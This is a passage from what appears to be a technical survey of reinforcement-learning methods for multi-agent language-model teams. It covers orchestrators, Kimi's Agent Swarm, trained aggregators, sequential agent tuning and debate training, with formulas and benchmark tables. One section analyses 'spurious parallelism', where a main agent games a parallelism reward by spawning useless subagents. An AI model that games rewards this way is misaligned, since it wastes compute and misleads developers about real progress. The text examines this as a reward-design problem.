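The Conductor normally commits to a complete plan before any worker has answered. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E³-ORCH*, describe an orchestrator that plans in stages:

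1. It reads the task, the results so far and a short profile of each worker, and writes a *milestone*, which is an intermediate goal that can be checked on its own.
2. It writes a plan for that milestone. The plan lists the subtasks, the worker for each one, and the other subtasks whose results it needs. These dependencies form a graph without loops.
3. Each subtask starts once the results it needs are ready, so independent subtasks run in parallel.
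4. The system condenses the results into one outcome, and the orchestrator either writes another milestone or stops.

In the running example, the first milestone might be to find the remainders that work, with three workers testing remainders 0, 1 and 2 in parallel. The second would be to count the matching numbers. If the workers disagreed on the first milestone, the orchestrator could make checking their results the next one.

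Ordinary GRPO compares complete runs, which may differ in every milestone, plan and worker output. Liu and colleagues use tree-shaped rollouts to compare individual decisions. They first sample two complete runs of a task and pick some of the milestones and plans at random. For each one, they keep everything before it, sample a replacement, and rerun everything after it. Branching at a milestone produces a new milestone and plan, while branching at a plan keeps the milestone. With four branches per expansion and two rounds, each task yields up to 16 additional runs.

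Each decision then gets three rewards. The performance reward depends on how many of the $n$ runs that passed through the decision succeeded. If $k$ did, it is

$$R_{\text{perf}}=1-\frac{B(k+1,\,2n-k+2)}{B(k+1,\,n-k+1)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. This is the probability that the decision has a higher true success rate than an imaginary one that failed all $n$ times, assuming that every success rate was equally likely at the start. One success in one run gives 0.83, and two in four give 0.92. A plain average would rank these the other way round, although a single success is weak evidence. The formula has a drawback, which is that it barely separates good decisions from excellent ones: four successes in four runs give 0.996, only 0.08 more than two in four. In practice it worked better than the plain average, which lowered scores by 1.7 to 3.3 points.

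The cost reward compares a decision with its *siblings*, the alternatives that branched from the same history. It is the siblings' average token count minus the decision's own, divided by the standard deviation. If three siblings use 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, their cost rewards are about +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The completeness reward is 1 if the decision has the right format and can be executed, and 0 otherwise. Removing it lowered the share of executable plans from 95.4% to 60.4%.

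Liu and colleagues normalise the three rewards separately and add them with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.1. The sum is the advantage for the tokens of that milestone or plan. The orchestrator and the workers started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and training changed only the orchestrator's weights. The "stronger" worker had twice the context length and twice the assigned price of the "weaker" one.

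The next table shows the results when Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method. It also includes Puppeteer, which chooses one agent at a time and was retrained with the same base model. The three columns are averages for competition maths, simulated household and shopping tasks, and difficult research questions.

| Version | Maths | Household and shopping | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.3 | 66.5 | 14.2 |
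| Without the cost reward | 50.6 | 65.1 | 13.5 |
| Ordinary rollouts instead of trees | 48.8 | 62.3 | 10.0 |
| One plan for the whole task | 46.3 | 60.7 | 10.3 |
| Puppeteer | 47.5 | 57.7 | 9.2 |

The full method beats Puppeteer by about 5 points in maths and research and 9 in household and shopping tasks. With ordinary rollouts instead of trees, the lead falls to about 1 point in maths and research and 5 in household and shopping tasks. Most of the advantage in maths and research therefore depends on the better training signal, not on the ability to write plans alone. Planning everything at the start lowers scores more than switching to ordinary rollouts does in maths and in household and shopping tasks, and nearly as much in research. It also uses 27% to 85% more tokens.

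### Editing one field of a team specification

Tree-shaped rollouts compare whole milestones and plans. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLATOR*, compare single fields. Their orchestrator, another 7-billion-parameter model, writes a specification of the whole team before work starts. A simplified one for the running example might look like this:

```yaml
- type: find_remainders
  base_role: math_analyst
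  duty: Find the remainders mod 3 for which 3 divides n(n+1).
  capacity_level: small
  ref: []
- type: count_numbers
  base_role: final_decider
  duty: Count the n from 1 to 100 with those remainders.
  capacity_level: medium
  ref: [find_remainders]
```

The base role comes from a fixed list and determines the worker's general instructions and tools. The orchestrator writes the duty. The capacity level selects a model with 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. The `ref` field lists the earlier agents whose outputs the worker receives. A program checks the specification before the team runs.

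The reward adds a bonus of up to 1.5 for low token use to the answer's score, then subtracts a penalty for the number of agents, the number of links and the depth of the graph. Wrong answers get a reduced token bonus, and invalid specifications get a negative reward. GRPO compares four specifications for each task. However, if a team succeeds with one oversized worker, GRPO also rewards the choice of that worker.

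Chen and colleagues therefore add a second comparison. They take a specification $y$ and change one field to get $\tilde y$. The change deletes one reference, replaces a custom duty with the generic one for that role, or lowers one worker's capacity by a level. They run the edited team and calculate $\Delta R=R(y)-R(\tilde y)$. The additional loss is

$$-w\,\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\Big(\beta\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta R)\,\big[s(y)-s(\tilde y)\big]\Big),\qquad w=\frac{\min(|\Delta R|,\,0.5)}{0.5},$$

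where $s$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the edited field alone, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss separates the two versions. The training ignores differences smaller than 0.01.

Suppose the edit changes `count_numbers` from medium to small. The team still answers 66, and the lower cost raises the reward from 2.1 to 2.3. Then $\Delta R$ is −0.2 and $w$ is 0.4, and the update makes "small" more likely relative to "medium" in that position. The tokens for the duties and references don't contribute to this loss. This is a form of counterfactual credit, because it estimates a choice's value by replacing the choice and measuring how the reward changes.

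The method has two weaknesses. All three edits remove something, so the comparison never tests whether an additional link or a larger worker would help. It also relies on one run of each version, so the edited field can get credit or blame for chance variation in a worker's output. Reusing the outputs of workers that the edit doesn't affect reduces this problem and saves computation.

Chen and colleagues also measured what each stage of training contributed. The first stage was supervised training on 500 specifications written by a 32-billion-parameter model. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

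| Training of the orchestrator | MMLU | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 46.2% | 4.3% |
| RL only | 48.5% | 75.8% | 65.0% |
| Supervised only | 72.9% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 83.1% | 93.4% | 85.4% |
| Supervised, then GRPO with edited fields | 84.3% | 94.3% | 86.2% |
| *Strongest single agent, no orchestrator* | *74.5%* | *93.3%* | *82.7%* |

Supervised training alone left the team below the strongest single agent on all three benchmarks. GRPO accounts for most of the later improvement. The edited fields add about one point of accuracy and reduce the workers' token use by 10% to 32%, but training uses about 21% more tokens. Raising the weight of the additional loss from 0.05 to 0.10 lowered accuracy to 78.4%, 87.3% and 77.6%, well below GRPO without edits.

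Some of COLLATOR's final gains over a single agent are small. On GSM8K, it scores only about one point higher than the best single-agent method, which samples several answers and takes a vote. On HumanEval, the difference is one problem out of 124.

### Workers that were not in training

An orchestrator that reads descriptions of its workers should be able to use new ones. To prepare the Conductor for different sets of workers, Nielsen and colleagues trained it further with a random subset available for each question. Restricted to open models, it then beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%. The Conductor had already trained with all of these models, so the result shows that it can adapt when some workers are missing but doesn't test whether it can use new ones.

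In a stricter test, Liu and colleagues replaced both 7-billion-parameter workers with GPT-5-mini, which had played no part in training, and left the orchestrator unchanged. The system's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 35.0% to 73.2%. Most of that increase comes from the better workers, since GPT-5-mini scored 48.3% when it answered directly and 60.7% when it could reflect and try again. But the orchestrator added 12.5 points to the higher of these scores, and it beat the other orchestration methods on all seven benchmarks.

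In another test, Liu and colleagues added a third, larger worker. On GAIA, a set of research tasks that require tools, their orchestrator improved from 20.5% to 23.1%, while MasRouter fell from 15.1% to 8.5%. The profiles in these tests ranked the workers by ability and cost. Liu and colleagues assume such rankings are accurate and did not test what happens when a profile is wrong.

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) prepares its model for new workers by varying the set of tools and their prices throughout training. The 8-billion-parameter model, developed at NVIDIA, sends one request at a time to other language models, search engines or code interpreters, for up to 50 turns. Because it can search and run code itself, it comes close to being a main agent. A failed run gets a reward of 0, while a successful one gets a weighted sum of scores for accuracy, cost, speed and the use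 of particular tools, with weights that represent a user's preferences.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the trained model scored 37.1%, against 35.1% for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient. On τ²-Bench, which tests the use of software functions, it called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps, yet beat an agent that used GPT-5 for every step. Su and colleagues also report that the model works well with tools that were not in its training.

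### When copying good runs is enough

RL requires running the workers repeatedly. An alternative that takes less compute is to collect successful runs from a strong model acting as the orchestrator and train a small model to copy its decisions. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) does this for planning problems such as stacking blocks and scheduling meetings. Its system, HALO, has 21 agents that repair a formal description of the problem or a draft plan, and the orchestrator only chooses which agent runs next. After each repair, a planning program searches for a plan and a validator checks it.

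To collect training data, Mangannavar and colleagues had GPT-5-mini make these choices and kept only the runs that ended in a valid plan. They started with about 200 of these runs, created variations by rewording the tasks and renaming objects, and used another language model to remove poor examples. This left 12,000 to 15,000 decisions, which they used to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Three fixed rules handle the obvious choices, about a third of the total.

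HALO did better than its teacher, GPT-5-mini. It solved 94.9% of the problems in PlanBench, against 91.6% for the teacher, and 88.8% of a set of scheduling and travel problems, against 51.5%. Orchestration costs fell from about 20 cents per task to 0.4 cents. Mangannavar and colleagues credit the filter, which discarded the teacher's failures, and the fixed rules, which cover cases that GPT-5-mini sometimes got wrong.

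HALO's supervised training was very different from COLLATOR's, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. HALO learned to choose one of 21 numbers from decisions in runs that a validator had accepted. COLLATOR's orchestrator had to write a whole specification, and its 500 examples mainly taught it to produce specifications that would run. Its low score shows that learning the format was not enough, but imitating successful specifications might still have worked.

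RL has a clearer advantage when the teacher uses the workers poorly. Su and colleagues found that GPT-5, when prompted to orchestrate, sent most of the work to GPT-5-mini, while a small Qwen model relied heavily on GPT-5. A student would tend to copy such patterns whenever they led to success. The Conductor could try alternatives, and for programming problems it learned to have Gemini and Claude plan and GPT-5 write the final code. This worked far better than the earlier workflows in which GPT-5 planned. Mangannavar and colleagues expect that HALO would need RL to find strategies its teacher never used, but they haven't yet trained such a version, so there is no direct comparison.

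### What frozen workers allow and prevent

Because the gradient never passes through the workers, they can be closed models available only through a paid API. Developers have one set of weights to train, and Nielsen and colleagues needed only two H100 GPUs to train the Conductor. But the workers still have to run. The training used 200 updates of 256 workflows each, or 51,200 workflows. At about three steps per workflow, that is roughly 150,000 calls to the workers.

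The main limitation is that the workers never learn to adapt to the plan. On several problems in BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, GPT-5 failed as the final checker because it ignored the strict output format. The Conductor succeeded when it gave that job to a much smaller open model. This avoided the problem but did not make GPT-5 any more likely to follow the format in the future.

More detailed instructions sometimes help, but they move the work to the orchestrator. An orchestrator that tells the solver to add the 33 multiples of 3 to the 33 numbers just below them has already solved the problem. It is then a main agent, and the team's success depends on its mathematical ability, though it is often a much smaller model than its workers.

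## Training some agents while the others stay frozen

When a trained agent does part of the task itself, RL can improve both the way it uses its teammates and its own work. The update is the policy gradient from before, except that the sum covers only the steps at which a trained agent wrote the output. With $\mathcal T$ for the set of trained agents,

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t:\,k_t\in\mathcal T}\Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

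The frozen agents are again part of the environment. If only the solver in the running example learns, it receives the checker's rejection of 33 as part of its next prompt, just as it would receive a search result.

### A trained main agent with frozen subagents

The largest published example is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) calls the trained agent an orchestrator, but it has its own search, browser and programming tools, so it is a main agent. It also has one tool that creates a subagent, with a name and a system prompt that the main agent writes, and another that gives a subagent a task. The main agent can start many subagents at once. Each returns a single message when it finishes, so their searches and intermediate reasoning don't fill up the main agent's context. In one demonstration, the main agent received 32 recordings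 of a video game, 24 hours in all, created one subagent per recording, and built a web page from their reports.

The Kimi Team runs the subagents on fixed checkpoints from an intermediate stage of training and excludes their outputs from the loss. It froze them to avoid instability and ambiguous credit assignment. Freezing addresses the instability directly but only partly solves the credit problem, because the main agent still gets credit for a badly chosen subtask when a subagent makes up for the mistake.

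For each problem, the training compares several runs and uses each run's reward minus the group's mean as its advantage. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 give advantages of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. It also ignores any token whose probability has moved outside a fixed range since the model generated it, whether the advantage is positive or negative. To save computation, training begins with small subagents and switches to larger ones later, so the main agent's teammates change during training, but not continuously.

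### Rewarding parallel work without paying for padding

The reward for the main agent has three terms:

$$r=r_{\text{perf}}+\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}.$$

The first term scores the final result. The second rewards the main agent for creating subagents. It counters what the Kimi Team calls *serial collapse*, in which the main agent does everything itself without exploring whether delegation would work better. The third rewards the share of subtasks that subagents complete. It counters *spurious parallelism*, in which the main agent creates many subagents to collect the second reward without dividing the task usefully. The weights on the second and third terms fall to zero during training.

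The extra terms are useful early in training and harmful late, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main agent succeeds on 60% of tasks alone but only 50% when it delegates, because it hasn't yet learned to divide tasks well. If the task result were the only reward, training would steer it away from delegation. With $\lambda_1=0.3$ and $\lambda_2=0.2$, if delegating earns the full parallel reward and subagents finish 90% of their subtasks, the average reward for delegating is 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.98, compared with 0.60 for working alone. The main agent therefore gets plenty of practice at delegation. If practice raises its success rate to 75%, delegation remains the better choice after the weights reach zero. If the rate stays at 50%, the main agent should go back to working alone, but training will favor that only once the extra terms are gone.

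The finishing reward is a weak defence on its own, because a main agent could collect both bonuses by creating ten trivial subtasks that don't help solve the problem. Whether this works depends on what $r_{\text{parallel}}$ measures. Zhang describes it as a reward for genuine speedup over a serial run, which would be hard to fake. The Kimi Team labels it an "instantiation reward", which suggests that creating subagents is enough. Zhang also points out that Moonshot has published too little about the optimiser, data and ablations for others to reproduce the training.

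The training tasks also encourage delegation. The Kimi Team wrote tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its step limit, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts don't tell the model to work in parallel.

### Critical steps and speedup

Counting subagents is a poor measure of parallel work, because the main agent has to wait for the slowest one. The Kimi Team instead counts *critical steps*, the steps on the longest chain of work that has to happen in sequence. A run consists of stages $t=1,\dots,T$. In each stage the main agent takes $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ steps, usually one, and may start a group of subagents, of which subagent $i$ takes $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ steps. Then

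$$\text{critical steps}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big).$$

Suppose the main agent takes 10 steps over a whole run and starts one group of three subagents, which take 20, 5 and 5 steps. The total work is 40 steps, but the critical path is only 10 + 20 = 30. An agent that did the same work alone would need all 40 steps, so the speedup is 40/30, or about 1.33. Dividing the subagents' work evenly would give a better result:

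| Main agent | Subagents | Total steps | Critical steps | Total ÷ critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20, 5, 5 | 40 | 30 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 20 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 20, 5, 5 and a useless 5 | 45 | 30 | 1.50 |

In the last row, a fourth subagent repeats another agent's search. This spurious parallel work raises the ratio from 1.33 to 1.50, but the number of critical steps stays at 30 and the run finishes no sooner. This is a good reason to limit critical steps, as Moonshot does in training and evaluation, instead of rewarding the ratio. The main agent's own steps also limit the speedup. It takes 10 of the 40 steps, so even if the rest were divided perfectly, the critical path would be longer than 10 steps and the speedup would be less than 4.

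A limit on critical steps does not limit the total cost. The useless subagent in the table adds no critical steps as long as it finishes before the slowest subagent. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a help page for users, warns that a swarm task uses several times as many credits as an ordinary agent task.

### How much the swarm helped

The Kimi Team compared a single K2.5 agent with the complete system, called Agent Swarm, on BrowseComp, WideSearch and an in-house benchmark. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. WideSearch tasks require collecting many facts, and the score combines how many of them the system found with how many were correct. The in-house benchmark includes mass downloads and very long documents.

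| Benchmark | Single K2.5 agent | Agent Swarm | Best other model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 77.9 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 76.2 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 | 45.8 (Claude Opus 4.5) |

Most of the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp may come from having more room for text rather than from delegation. The single agent had a context of 256,000 tokens, and any run that exceeded this limit counted as a failure. A single agent that discarded its history each time the context filled up scored 74.9. The swarm beat that agent by 3.5 points in one run of the benchmark. The swarm could also do much more work, since each subagent could take up to 100 steps in addition to the main agent's 15.

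The gain in speed is clearer. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a target score of 30% three times as fast as a single agent, and a target of 70% about 4.5 times as fast. As the target increased, the single agent's running time rose steeply, while the swarm's rose only a little.

Moonshot's reasons for freezing the subagents are plausible, and the system works, but the published results don't isolate the effect of freezing or show that it was necessary. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training, so the main agent evidently learned something. But the benchmark comparison doesn't include an untrained main agent with the same subagents, or a team whose subagents also trained. Other researchers have tested the effect of training the subagents too, but with smaller teams.

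### What changed in later Kimi models

Moonshot has since enlarged the swarm without announcing a different way to train it. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, raised the maximum to 300 subagents and 4,000 tool calls per task. The swarm now runs on Kimi K3, and Moonshot still compares the main agent to a football coach who learns while the players stay the same.

Frozen subagents don't learn while the main agent is learning to direct them, but they may already have had a lot of training. According to the technical report *Kimi K3* (2026), the model's RL covered general, agentic and programming tasks. Diogenes / Oratis's study notes on the report, also titled *Kimi K3*, describe nine RL experts that were trained separately before further training combined their abilities in one model. If K3's subagents are copies of the main model, as K2.5's were, they start out with these abilities.

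The swarm is also less necessary for K3 on BrowseComp, the benchmark where it had seemed most useful. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports 90.4% with a context of a million tokens and no method for shortening the history. That is 12 points above what K2.5's swarm achieved six months earlier. A better model with a longer context has overtaken that swarm in accuracy, but delegation still has an advantage in speed.

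### Training only the agent that combines the answers

Moonshot's main agent acts before and after its subagents, while an aggregator acts only at the end of the workflow. Several frozen solvers answer the question independently, and the aggregator reads their solutions and writes the final answer. If three solvers work on the running example and answer 33, 33 and 66, a majority vote returns 33. An aggregator can detect that two of the solutions leave out the numbers one less than a multiple of 3. It can also write a correct answer when all three solutions are wrong, whereas a vote can only return one of the solvers' answers.

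*The Majority is not always right* (2025) uses RL to train such an aggregator, called AggLM, from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. On four sets of competition maths problems, with solutions from the same model that had produced the training data, AggLM beat both majority voting and an untrained Qwen3 aggregator by three to seven points. The comparison with the untrained aggregator matters most, because the model and the candidate solutions are the same, and only the training differs. Another test with the same two aggregators shows smaller gains:

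| Aggregator | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 28.51 | 17.79 | 16.30 | 12.08 |
| AggLM-1.7B, trained | 29.96 | 19.77 | 17.03 | 12.76 |

The improvement here is 0.7 to 2.0 points. AggLM also kept its lead when combining solutions from models stronger than the one that supplied its training data, so it hadn't just learned to recognize patterns in one weak model's solutions.

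The mix of training examples affects what an aggregator learns. The paper calls a set of solutions easy if the majority answer is correct and hard if it is not. If every set is easy, an aggregator that always copies the majority answer gets full reward, so evaluating the arguments brings no extra reward. If every set is hard, it can do well by rejecting the majority answer. With 80% easy sets, copying the majority still gets an average reward of 0.8, but an aggregator that can tell good arguments from bad ones gets more. The paper therefore tests different proportions of easy and hard sets.

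*How to Train a Leader* (2025) applies the same idea to an agent that can also send its work back to the team. Its method, multi-agent guided leader policy optimization (MLPO), works as follows:

1. Before the RL begins, each of the $K$ frozen agents writes four independent solutions to every training task.
2. Supervised fine-tuning prepares the leader.
3. The leader receives a task together with solutions from the other agents and writes several answers.
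4. A variant of GRPO compares these answers and updates the leader alone.

With three agents, this means storing 12 solutions per task. Choosing one from each agent would give 4³ = 64 combinations. The agents don't have to run again during this phase, whereas the Conductor's workers had to run for every new plan.

This arrangement also avoids a problem Zhao and colleagues found with GRPO in teams, where outputs in the same group often answer different prompts. Here the stored solutions are part of a fixed prompt, so every answer in the group responds to the same text. If one of the leader's answers scores higher, it can't be because the leader was given better solutions.

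The simplification holds only for the first round. In later rounds, the agents respond to something the leader has written, so their responses depend on how good a leader it was. An extended version, MLPO+, handles this with a second phase of training on responses collected from later rounds. But the agents wrote those responses to an earlier version of the leader, so the responses become less representative as the leader keeps learning. The first-round solutions never go out of date, because the agents that wrote them are frozen and had not seen anything from the leader.

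The solvers are frozen, like an orchestrator's workers, so they never adapt to the aggregator. The aggregator would benefit if they tried different methods or stated clearly which cases they had covered.

### Methods that the label does not fit

The survey by Zhang and colleagues that supplies the three strategies lists MALT, Optima and ACC-Collab among methods that train selected agents. That label doesn't seem to fit, because each of these methods trains every agent in the finished team.

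*MALT* (2024) trains all three models in a team: a generator that answers the question, a verifier that criticises the answer, and a refiner that uses both to write the final version. To collect data, it builds a tree for each question. The generator writes $n$ answers, the verifier writes $n$ critiques of each answer, and the refiner writes $n$ revisions for each critique. With $n=3$, this gives 3 answers, 9 critiques and 27 revisions. The revisions' scores then help label the earlier outputs as good or bad.

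In the running example, one critique of the answer 33 might point out the missing numbers, and all three revisions that follow might give 66. Another might approve of 33, and its three revisions might all repeat the mistake. The two critiques form a training pair for the verifier, with the first preferred. MALT trains each agent on its own pairs with supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, which makes the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one.

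There is still a case for grouping MALT with partial training. All the data come from the original three models, so each agent learns to work with teammates that haven't changed. But all three change in training, so the trained refiner receives critiques from a trained verifier whose work it has never seen. The method therefore avoids a moving target during training but may leave the agents mismatched afterwards.

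*Optima* (2024) aims to train a team as a unified system, with no frozen members, so that it solves tasks better and spends fewer tokens on messages between agents. *ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024) trains a team of two, an actor and a critic, and aims to make both specialists in collaboration. This critic is a language model and a full member of the team, unlike the critic in PPO, which is a network that only predicts rewards.

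All three change every agent's weights, so they belong with the methods that train every agent. Classifying them by whose weights change leaves out whether an agent learns from its teammates' current behaviour or from their behaviour before training, which can matter just as much for stability.

### Taking turns

A team can train all its agents by updating them one at a time while the others stay frozen. Suppose a planner can write its plan in words or equations, and the solver can follow only one format at a time. The planner currently writes equations and the solver follows words, so the team fails. If each agent is trained as though the other will stay the same, both should switch, but if they switch at the same time, they still don't match. If the planner switches first, the team succeeds and the solver no longer needs to change.

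Taking turns can also leave a team stuck. Suppose a team succeeds on 60% of tasks when both agents use words, 90% when both use equations, and none when they differ. A team that has settled on words will stay there, because either agent would lower the success rate by switching alone. Updating both together could move the team to equations, if both agents happen to use them in some rollouts.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SAT*, develop this idea as Sequential Agent Tuning. One stage of training for a team of three goes like this:

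1. The current team runs on a batch of tasks, and the method estimates advantages from these runs.
2. Agent 1 learns from them while agents 2 and 3 stay fixed. A limit $\delta_1$ on the KL divergence, a measure of how far its output probabilities have moved, keeps the update small.
3. The team runs again with the new version of agent 1, and agent 2 learns from these new runs.
4. The team runs once more with both updated agents, and agent 3 learns.

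The order in which the agents are updated can change from one stage to the next. The method needs new runs before it updates agent 2, because the old ones were collected with an earlier version of its teammate. These new runs take a lot of compute. If each update needs 64 rollouts, a stage that updates three agents in turn takes 192, whereas joint training can update all three from the same 64.

SAT comes with what Xie and colleagues call a monotonic improvement guarantee. Write $\hat\pi^{\,i-1}$ for the team just before agent $i$ learns and $\hat\pi^{\,i}$ for the team just afterwards. Then

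$$J(\hat\pi^{\,i})-J(\hat\pi^{\,i-1})\ \ge\ L_i-\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,A_{\max}\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\delta_i}-\frac{\zeta_i}{1-\gamma}.$$

$L_i$ is the predicted gain, based on the advantages, from the new version of agent $i$ in the situations the old team encountered. The second term allows for the new team encountering different situations. It depends on the discount $\gamma$, the largest possible advantage $A_{\max}$ and the limit $\delta_i$. The last term allows for an error of $\zeta_i$ in the estimated advantages. Adding these bounds over all the agents gives a bound for the whole stage, with a further deduction when the estimates come from a limited number of runs.

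The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that $\gamma$ is less than 1, and that agents acting at the same moment choose independently, given what the team has written so far. It also assumes that the limit $\delta_i$ holds in every possible situation, which for language models means every text an agent might read. But engineers can measure the divergence only on the texts they sample.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the inequality is weaker than its name suggests. It guarantees an improvement only if the predicted gain exceeds the deductions. But the limit on the update also restricts the gain. With exact advantages,

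$$L_i\le\frac{2A_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\delta_i},$$

because a small change in the output probabilities can produce only a small change in the average advantage. The deduction for new situations is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times this maximum. With $\gamma=0.9$, $A_{\max}=1$ and $\delta_i=0.01$, the gain can be at most 1.41 and the deduction is 12.73, nine times as large. A smaller $\delta_i$ reduces both by the same factor. For any discount of 0.5 or higher, the right-hand side can therefore never be positive. The bound limits how much damage an update can do, which is useful, but it doesn't establish that the update helps. Trust region policy optimization, an older method for single agents, has a tighter bound in which the deduction shrinks in proportion to $\delta$ instead of its square root, so that small enough steps can guarantee an improvement.

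The case for SAT therefore rests on its experiments. Xie and colleagues report that three trained agents with 4 billion parameters each, 12 billion in all, beat Qwen3-32B by an average of 3.9% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. This comparison alone doesn't show how much of the difference comes from training the agents in turn, rather than from the additional training or from having three agents.

### Replacing an agent after training

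SAT is also meant to let developers replace one agent with a stronger model without retraining the others, but the new model must first go through an alignment step that brings its output probabilities within the permitted distance of the old agent's. The other agents then receive roughly the kind of text they learned to use. But a stronger model that closely imitates a weaker one can't show much of its extra ability at first and has to regain it in later updates. The same form of bound applies to the new team, with the same weakness as before, and it doesn't guarantee that the score will rise.

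Xie and colleagues replaced two of the three 4-billion-parameter agents with 8-billion-parameter ones, and the team's score rose by 10.4%. The swap clearly did not seriously harm the team's cooperation. But it also increased the team's size from 12 to 20 billion parameters, and better models would probably raise the scores of many teams, however those teams had been trained. A stronger test would be to make the same replacement in a team whose agents had all trained at the same time and check whether its score rose less.

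## Training all agents together

Joint training updates every agent from the same batch of team runs, instead of collecting new runs for each agent in turn. Each agent's outputs contribute to the policy gradient just as they would if the other agents were frozen. The hard part is calculating $\Psi_t$, the factor that weights each output, from runs in which the other agents are changing too. Joint training methods differ mainly in how they calculate it.

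### Debaters and a verifier

MAPoRL, an early method from Park, Han and colleagues (*MAPoRL2*, 2025), uses RL to train a whole team to debate. Every agent first answers a question alone. In each later turn, every agent reads all the earlier answers and writes a new one. A majority vote over the last answers decides the result.

A separately trained model, the verifier, estimates the probability that each answer is correct. With $V$ for this score, $A$ agents and $T$ turns, agent $i$'s reward for its answer $s_{t,i}$ at turn $t$ is

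$$R_{t,i}=\frac{V(s_{t,i})+\sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}\,\frac1A\sum_{j}V(s_{t',j})}{\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}}.$$

This is a weighted average of the answer's own score and the team's average score in each later turn. Suppose two agents debate the running example for two turns, with $\gamma=1$. The first agent answers 33 but also writes that n² + n = n(n + 1), and the verifier scores this answer 0.1. If both agents then score 0.9 in the second turn, the answer of 33 earns (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.5. If both score 0.1, it earns 0.1. An agent can therefore earn credit for a wrong answer that helps the others, although it earns the same credit if they would have found the solution anyway.

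PPO uses these rewards to compute updates, with a critic that takes the question and the debate so far as input. Park and colleagues trained two copies of Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.4 billion parameters, and tested teams of three. They trained only the second and third turns, so the first answers still came from the original model. The next table shows how often answers to GSM8K problems changed between turns.

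| Agents | Turn | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2 | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Untrained | 3 | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| Trained | 2 | 14.3% | 2.3% |
| Trained | 3 | 3.6% | 2.4% |

Untrained agents abandoned correct answers about as often as they fixed wrong ones, and in the third turn the debate made them worse. Trained agents rarely gave up a correct answer, but they hadn't become better at maths. When Park and colleagues gave them the questions without any debate to read, they scored 60.4% and 61.1%, against 60.9% for the original model. This is better evidence of learned cooperation than a higher team score would be, because a team's score could also rise if its agents simply got better at maths. The skill also carried over to other tasks. Agents trained on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, scored 72.0% on GSM8K after three turns, compared with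 64.0% for untrained agents.

To train debaters by imitation, Park and colleagues generated 12,800 debates between untrained models, kept the best 1,280 and fine-tuned the models on them. Accuracy fell by about 11 points in both later turns of the debate. HALO's orchestrator learned well from filtered runs, but a stronger model had produced those runs, whereas the debaters were copying their own untrained behaviour.

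Extra bonuses for good debating had little effect. With a bonus for switching to a correct majority answer, such corrections, minus the reverse mistakes, rose from 17.6% to 19.2% of answers. A bonus for wrong answers that led others to the right one brought a relative improvement of 17%, or about a quarter of a percentage point.

Park and colleagues also use a simple game to argue that training one agent at a time isn't enough. In each turn, an agent can work independently for a reward of $r_I$ or collaborate for a smaller reward $r_C$. Enough collaboration brings both agents a reward of 1 in later turns. For a two-turn game with a fixed partner that collaborates with probability $p$, they find that the learning agent should collaborate only if

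$$p\,(1-r_I)\ \ge\ r_I-r_C.$$

This condition applies to a game in which both agents have to collaborate in the first turn. If $r_I=0.5$ and $r_C=0.2$, then $p$ has to be at least 0.6. An agent whose partner collaborates half the time therefore learns to work alone and gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, although two collaborators would each get 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. In longer games of 10 and 20 turns, agents that adapted to a fixed partner tended to avoid collaboration, while pairs that adapted to each other collaborated much more. The argument assumes that the fixed partner is a poor collaborator, so it gives little reason to avoid freezing a partner that already cooperates well.

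### One advantage for every agent

MAPoRL needs a verifier and a critic, both of which are additional models to train. Multi-agent GRPO (MAGRPO), which Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, needs neither if a program can score the team's output. For each task it collects $G$ joint samples, each with one response from every agent. If $r_\tau^{(g)}$ is the reward of sample $g$ at turn $\tau$ and the task lasts $H$ turns, the advantage at turn $t$ is

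$$A_t^{(g)}=R_t^{(g)}-\frac1G\sum_{h=1}^{G}R_t^{(h)},\qquad R_t^{(g)}=\sum_{\tau=t}^{H-1}r_\tau^{(g)}.$$

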